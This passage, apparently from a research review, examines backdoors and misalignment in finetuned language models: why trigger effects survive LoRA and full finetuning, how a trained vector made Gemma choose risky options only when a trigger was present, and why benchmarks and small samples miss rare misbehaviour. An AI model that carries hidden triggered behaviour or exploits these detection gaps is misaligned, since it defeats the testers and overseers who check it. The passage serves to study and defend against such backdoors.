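Much of the reduction in attack success came from dropping part of the original weights' contribution. This step alone reduced attack success with the string trigger to 10% in RoBERTa and 23% in LLaMA. The overlap penalty alone left success with the sentence trigger at 94% and 98%. As written, the penalty may not select directions. If W is square and has full rank, its singular directions span the whole space, so the penalty only shrinks A and B.

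### The same protection for good and bad behaviour

An update doesn't change behaviour that depends only on directions it maps to zero, whether that behaviour is a safeguard or a backdoor. Clean training data don't contain the backdoor's trigger, so the vector that the trigger adds to a layer's input may be nearly perpendicular to all the training activations. In that case, even full finetuning by plain gradient descent would hardly change the trigger's effect, which may be one reason full finetuning often failed to remove backdoors.

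The same argument applies to refusals of request types that never appear in the finetuning data. But the protection is unreliable in practice. Xue and Mirzasoleiman cite earlier work in which both LoRA and full finetuning weakened models' safeguards.

Looking at which inputs an adapter responds to may not reveal a backdoor either. Wang and colleagues trained a fixed vector that made Gemma choose risky options when a trigger was present and safe ones otherwise. Although they added the same vector to the last token of every prompt, the model chose as intended on almost all new examples of the same kind. They tentatively suggest that the vector changes what the last token attends to, so the model's existing attention layers detect the trigger. An adapter can therefore create a conditional behaviour without detecting the condition itself.

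### Retained skills and retained conduct

Ordinary benchmarks can miss these effects. After LoRA finetuning on SST-2, the LLaMA classifier with the string trigger was 95.9% accurate on clean inputs, but its backdoor still worked every time. Llama 3.1 8B lost only 3 points on TruthfulQA at rank 128, although a third of its answers to open-ended questions were misaligned. TruthfulQA scores did fall sharply for Mistral and Gemma, so the same benchmark may show the problem clearly in one model and barely at all in another.

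Safety benchmarks also cover only some kinds of behaviour. Rao and colleagues saw no strong sign of misalignment on StrongREJECT's harmful requests, even though their models gave harmful answers to harmless questions. Refusal tests and open questions measure different behaviours, so a model can change on one but not the other.

A change in behaviour can also look like a loss of skill, for example when a model refuses a programming question that it could solve. Reading the failed answers, or counting refusals separately, would show whether finetuning changed the model's behaviour or reduced its skill.

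Detecting uncommon misbehaviour requires many samples. If 3.4% of answers are misaligned, as in the repeated rank-32 runs, a sample of 50 has about an 18% chance of containing none. A backdoor may never show up in tests without its trigger, however many answers the testers collect.

Measuring the average output change has the same weakness. Suppose one text in 10,000 contains a trigger, and the squared output change is 100 times as large on that text as on the others. The larger change on that text raises the average by only about 1%.
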